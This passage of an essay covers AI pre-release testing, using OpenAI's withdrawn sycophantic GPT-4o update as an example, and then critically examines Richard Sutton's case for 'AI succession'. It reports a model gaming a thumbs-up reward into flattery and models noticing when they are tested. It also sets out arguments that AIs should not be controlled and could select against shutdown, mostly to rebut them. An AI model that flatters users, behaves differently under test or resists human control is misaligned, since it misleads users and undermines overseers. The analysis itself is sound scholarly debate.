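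The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, has a panel of experts grade the main AI developers. In the July 2025 ratings, only three of the seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with large-scale harm such as biological or cyber attacks. The best overall grade among the eight companies rated that December was a C+.

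The low grades should not carry too much weight, because the institute has a position on how fast AI should develop and its panel has to rely largely on what companies disclose. A company that tests its systems well but publishes little will get a poor grade. The gap between companies is more informative, because it suggests that Barto's criticism applies much better to some of them than to others.

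### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, seven weeks after Barto's interview, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, validated doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behaviour could have served as an example in Barto's 2019 article. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a long account of the failure a few days later.

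The reward caused the flattery. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this favoured agreement. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. As with the bonus at the junction, the model learned to increase a sensible measure of progress at the expense of the help that the measure was supposed to represent.

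OpenAI had tested the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for flattery, and it released the update because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

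The case supports Barto, though the failure differs slightly from the one in his quotation. OpenAI's testing process did produce a warning, but the company gave it too little weight. A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one may make OpenAI look worse than less open competitors, since we know the details only because OpenAI published them.

### What the law now requires

The European Union and California now require AI companies to test or report on the most powerful general-purpose models, but neither requirement was in force when Barto spoke.

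Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and developers must document the results. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, such as when to bring in outside evaluators. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

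California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law lets companies choose their tests. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

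These laws show that legislators came to share some of Barto's concern, but not that companies now test well, which would require evidence from inspections and enforcement. The laws also focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That definition would probably exclude a chatbot that flatters millions of people into slightly worse decisions, although this kind of harm is much closer to what Barto was describing.

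### Release as a form of testing

The companies' main reply is that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI argued in 2023 that there is a limit to what laboratory work can reveal, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore favours what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems, watching what happens and correcting the faults. On this view, holding a model back until it is perfect would only leave society unprepared for a much more powerful system later.

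The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, independently supports the first part of this argument. It found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. One reason is that models have become better at telling when someone is testing them, a problem that engineers testing a bridge do not face.

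The bridge comparison is unfair in two other ways. Engineers know roughly what loads a bridge will carry, whereas people can type anything into a chatbot. A company can also replace a faulty model within a day or so, as OpenAI did, while a collapsed bridge takes far longer to replace. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people did on its advice, and a developer can't withdraw a model at all once the public has downloaded its weights.

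The GPT-4o update also shows a weakness in iterative deployment. OpenAI first tried the update on a small group, as the approach recommends, but the trial favoured a bad model because it measured whether people liked the answers. Gradual release can catch a fault only if someone is looking for it or users complain, and users are unlikely to complain about being told they are right.

Barto's comparison is most accurate about who bears the risk. People who use a new model are taking part in a test, usually without knowing it, while the company collects the data and the subscription fees. Gradual release would be easier to defend if companies asked for volunteers, started with uses where mistakes do little harm, and decided in advance which results would make them stop.

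Bridge engineers have also had to learn some of this. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and began to sway as crowds walked across it, because people unconsciously adjusted their steps to the movement and made it worse. The designers had followed the existing standards, which didn't cover the effect. They closed the bridge after two days, fitted dampers, and had about 2,000 volunteers walk across it before it reopened in 2002. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes invite users to opt in to early testing and give feedback before a launch.

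## Sutton's case for AI succession and the replies

Sutton argued for AI succession well before he won the Turing Award. Succession here means the transfer of power and resources from present-day humans to AI or AI-augmented humans. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a conference at the University of Toronto in June 2023 that some AI systems might one day be more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. A month later, the World AI Conference in Shanghai showed his recorded talk "AI Succession", in which he urged people to prepare for the change and not to fear it.

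The idea predates Sutton's case for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in the 1980s, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classed the view under "Let the Smarter Beings Win" and remarked that most AI researchers don't realise anyone really holds it.

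After the award Sutton became, if anything, more enthusiastic. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that AI would be an "unalloyed good" for the world (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). He was more careful with Patel that September, saying that succession could also turn out badly. His 2026 lectures at MIT in May (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026) and in Shanghai in July (胡) were about OaK, his design for a learning agent, rather than succession, but this is not evidence that he has changed his mind.

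### Four premises

Sutton gave Patel the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton called all four premises "clear and sure to happen" and concluded that succession is inevitable. Patel accepted the premises and the conclusion, so they spent the rest of the conversation discussing how people should feel about succession.

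Countries can act together to prevent a particular thing even though humanity has no single government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while disagreeing about much else. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, gives two conditions for a treaty on AI: a common interest and a way to check that everyone complies. Checking is harder, because software is easy to alter and hide. But he points out that very few companies make the most advanced chips, and that manufacturers could build chips that run only approved code. He concedes that this would fail if training became far cheaper. So the lack of a world authority makes superintelligence difficult to prevent, which is a weaker claim than Sutton needs.

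Sutton has given probabilities for when researchers will understand intelligence. In March 2025 he told BetaKit there was a 25 percent chance of human-like intelligence by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. In July 2026 he gave 10 percent for 2030 and 50 percent for 2040, according to *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. If both forecasts were about the same event, he had become more cautious about the near term. Sixteen months without a breakthrough would alone have lowered the 25 percent only to about 20, assuming he had spread the probability evenly over the period.

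But the later forecast is for when people will understand intelligence "at a deep level", and someone could build a human-like system without understanding it. The premise has no deadline, so neither forecast counts against it, though both matter for estimating how long people have to prepare. In an interview the same day, Sutton cited 2040 as the median estimate for general intelligence and said it could come ten years sooner or twenty years later.

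The idea that AI progress will continue past human level is less disputed. Bengio, who shares few of Sutton's conclusions, also sees no scientific reason to think humans are at the peak of intelligence. He adds that a company with one AI as good as its best AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would probably speed up the next advance.

Sutton's argument depends most on the premise that the most intelligent end up with the power, which is also the premise with the least support. The cleverest people don't run most countries, since laws, votes, inherited money and armies all affect who has power. Sutton could reply that the differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the difference he has in mind between people and AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, raised a related doubt in Toronto. He said there were "virtually zero instances"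 in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and that people who expect this from AI are thinking in terms of dominance. According to Rifat, Sutton agreed and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. His position is kinder as a result, but it gives less reason to expect the most intelligent to gain power.

Agüera y Arcas's history is doubtful, though. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio cites the other human species that have disappeared and more than 900 species lost in the past 500 years. He also uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of gorillas, which are in danger because they are in the way of things people want more, although nobody has made killing them a goal. Extinction as a side effect is compatible with Agüera y Arcas's point about deliberate extermination, but the harm to the gorillas would be the same. Sutton chose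 an unfortunate comparison when he asked Patel whether we might be "like the Neanderthals that give rise to Homo sapiens". Neanderthals were a separate branch of the human family that died out after modern humans reached Europe, leaving a small share of their DNA in people alive today.

Even if each of the four premises is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 percent. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests, because it covers augmented humans. He would count it as succession if our great-grandchildren used implants to think faster and still ran the world. Few people would mind that as much as being ruled by machines.

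Calling the outcome inevitable may also make it more likely. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option. Bengio answers this attitude with the example of climate activists, who keep going although some harm is already certain, because they can still reduce the rest. Speakers on the Toronto panel, moderated by Gillian Hadfield of the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, similarly agreed that technological progress can look inevitable, but that history includes unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter.

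### From replication to design

Sutton treats the question of whether succession would be good separately. His broadest reason for welcoming it draws on the history of the universe. He told Patel that dust gathered into stars, stars gave rise to planets, life appeared on planets, and living things are now giving rise to designed ones. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. A designer who does understand intelligence can change it deliberately and much faster, and designed AIs could go on to design others. Sutton also took up this theme in his first large talk after the award, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

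This is a much better reason to think the change would be important than to think it would be good. An event can be a turning point in the history of life and still be terrible for those alive at the time, like the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs. Sutton asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", but the universe has no preferences. If the successors could enjoy their lives, that would count in favor of the change, but Sutton didn't argue to Patel that they could.

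Current AI also fits the story poorly. Bengio points out that engineers design how a system learns, not how it behaves, and that what it learns is extremely complex and opaque. A developer can copy a large language model a million times without being able to explain most of its answers, which is close to Sutton's definition of replication. OaK might not change this. Sutton told the MIT audience that its core could fit in about five pages of code, but the agent would build its own concepts from experience. Nobody would have designed those concepts, so people would understand the learning rule but might not understand the resulting mind.

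Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from similar facts about evolution and competition but takes the opposite attitude to AI succession. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates depending on those traits, and that AI systems do all three. He expects companies and armies under pressure to adopt whichever systems work best and give them more and more work. In an essay for TIME, he argued that people will also select against AIs that are easy to turn off, because people will come to depend on the others. He expects the most influential AIs to be "selfish", which he explains in lecture slides from 2024 as favouring themselves and their own kind.

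The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that such a drastic conclusion should have a formal model behind it. A toy model shows how the reasoning works. Suppose one AI program in a hundred tends to avoid shutdown, and this helps it spread 10 percent faster than the others in each generation. After 49 generations, programs with this tendency outnumber the rest, though nobody chose that outcome. But if developers also find and delete a tenth of these programs in every generation, their growth factor relative to the others is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and they slowly die out.

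Boudry and Friederich's main objection in *The Selfish Machine?* is based on this kind of human selection. They argue that AI developers can select for obedience, even in a ruthless market, just as breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing the tamer animals. They accept that the danger would be grave if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. This is awkward for Sutton, who thinks people should not insist on controlling what AIs want, because giving up control brings the situation closer to the one in which Hendrycks is right.

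### Successors as offspring

Sutton says people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to regard them as strangers and be horrified. He finds it puzzling that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

Patel replied that being related to someone doesn't make their values acceptable. He said that Nazis were human, and that anyone who learned the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls states or nuclear weapons, and that how people feel about change depends on what they think of the present. He thinks the present is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is not very good, though perhaps the best there has been.

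Sutton's answer doesn't meet the objection, because someone with no say in the government still has reason to care whether the next one is worse. As for the record, Patel pointed out that Russians in the 1900s had good reason to want change but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting it. Sutton then appealed to modesty, saying that people should not feel entitled to have the future go their way because they were here first, and should concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can control much better than the universe. He also thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist on one future for everyone, since others will want different ones and the result is conflict.

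The comparison with children supports Patel's position more than Sutton's. Parents try to teach their daughter honesty, though they don't usually plan her career. Patel suggested likewise teaching AI to tell the truth and refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel doubted it and said parents manage without them. By the end, Sutton had said it was "all good" to teach general principles, while predicting that the children would still develop values that seem strange to their parents, a position most people who work on alignment could accept.

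Parents also have an advantage over AI developers, because a child is born with roughly the same instincts as her parents and depends on them for many years. Bengio warns against assuming that AIs will share our basic instincts, since developers train them very differently, often to maximise a reward.

Sutton's Openmind institute is now working with a company in Beijing on a "robot kindergarten", where sturdy robots can learn by trial and error for months without breaking. In the July 2026 interview he described raising robots until they are mature enough to join human society and serve it. In Toronto he had asked whether AIs should always be servants, so this is at least a different emphasis, although the interview question was about care for the elderly and a shortage of teachers.

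### Cooperation or control

Sutton's political argument is that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control. He told the Singapore audience that central authorities may abuse their power or become authoritarian, and that control based on fear divides parties who could have lived together peacefully. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which many people and AIs pursue different goals and still find it worthwhile to work together. According to NUS News, he would rather improve AIs' surroundings than alter the AIs. People who grow up where it is irrational to cooperate don't cooperate, and he expects the same of AIs.

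Bengio shares the fear of authoritarian government but disagrees about when cooperation is rational. He argues that deals between people or countries work only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other. Suppose two parties dispute something worth 100, and a deal would give the stronger one 60. If it fights instead, it loses 20 whatever the outcome and wins everything with probability p, so fighting is worth 100p − 20 on average. That is more than 60 only if p is above 0.8. Below that threshold, even a purely selfish party does better to share. A superintelligence's chance of defeating people might be well above the threshold, and good surroundings would then be little protection unless the AI also valued cooperation for its own sake.

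Sutton could reply that there will be many AIs and they will restrain each other. Bengio considers a version of this argument in which good AIs outnumber bad ones, but he isn't convinced, because attack may be easier than defence. A single rogue AI could release an engineered virus that spreads while everyone else is still looking for a cure.

At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton said that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some people and organisations stoke it because they benefit, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Bengio's *FAQ* contains a formula that helps to find where the two men part:

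risk = A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is the probability that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and C is the probability that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that existing defences protect us anyway. With A = 0.5, B = 0.1, C = 0.2 and D = 0.5, the risk is 7 percent. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Sutton's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 suggest that he wouldn't make A tiny, so to be confident he must think that very few people will misuse such systems, that AIs with their own goals will mostly be harmless, or that society can defend itself.

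The two also disagree about publishing research. Sutton said in July 2026 that spreading knowledge widely reduces the risk of misuse, and Openmind gives its research away. Bengio says the question is painful for him, and asks whether scientists should publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He would rather reduce the power of the big laboratories by putting outsiders on their boards and giving trusted researchers controlled access to their models.

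Bengio and his colleagues also propose a technical alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be trained to explain events and estimate probabilities, and would have no goals of its own. If it worked, people could have much of the benefit of superhuman AI without creating a successor. Sutton would probably not call it intelligent, since he told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". Bengio himself raised a more practical difficulty in 2023, which is that someone could easily write a program that uses such a system's answers to pursue a goal.

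### Who accepts the idea, and who would consent

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why the view spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit expects the resulting discomfort to favour ideologies that make the builder a hero and the outcome a happy one. He lists contempt for humanity, the idea that AIs are our children, and inevitability among the materials for such ideologies. Sutton's case contains milder forms of all three, and Kulveit quotes him on AIs as children.

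Explaining why people hold a belief can't show that it is false. Sutton's remark about people who profit from fear is the same sort of argument aimed at the other side, and it fails as a reply to Bengio for the same reason. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether the claims are true, though he also calls successionism "false and dangerous". His appendix has more direct objections. He argues, for example, that some form of succession may be desirable one day, perhaps after humanity has become much wiser, but that people confuse this with the claim that the form we are likely to get is desirable.

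Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton in 2024, accepts that distinction and builds his position on it. On his podcast *The Trajectory*, he asks researchers and philosophers how to define and create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new forms of value. He thinks it would be a disaster for an unconscious machine to replace humanity, however intelligent it was. He and the writer Robert Wright discussed which kinds of succession to avoid on the NonZero Newsletter (2026). Faggella's position is more demanding than Sutton's and easier to defend, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so no one could currently tell whether an AI met his standard.

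Sutton's own safeguard is consent. He told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Opinion polls give some evidence of whether people would consent, though they can't settle whether succession would be good. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 US adults. In it, 64 percent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, and its survey covered one country and did not ask about succession. Some of the 64 percent might accept an AI that was safe. But Sutton's free AI citizens would, by design, not be controllable, so it would be surprising if most of these people agreed to hand over power to them.

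Kulveit argues more bluntly that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. Sutton might answer that it will come gradually, through many small decisions to let a machine do something it does better. Each decision could be voluntary, but a person who refuses would still have to live with the results of everyone else's choices.

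This condition also conflicts with Sutton's first claim, that succession is inevitable. If it is, it will happen whether or not people agree, so their agreement is no safeguard. He could resolve the conflict by saying that succession is certain and people can choose only its form, but he did not tell Patel what should happen if most people reject every form on offer.
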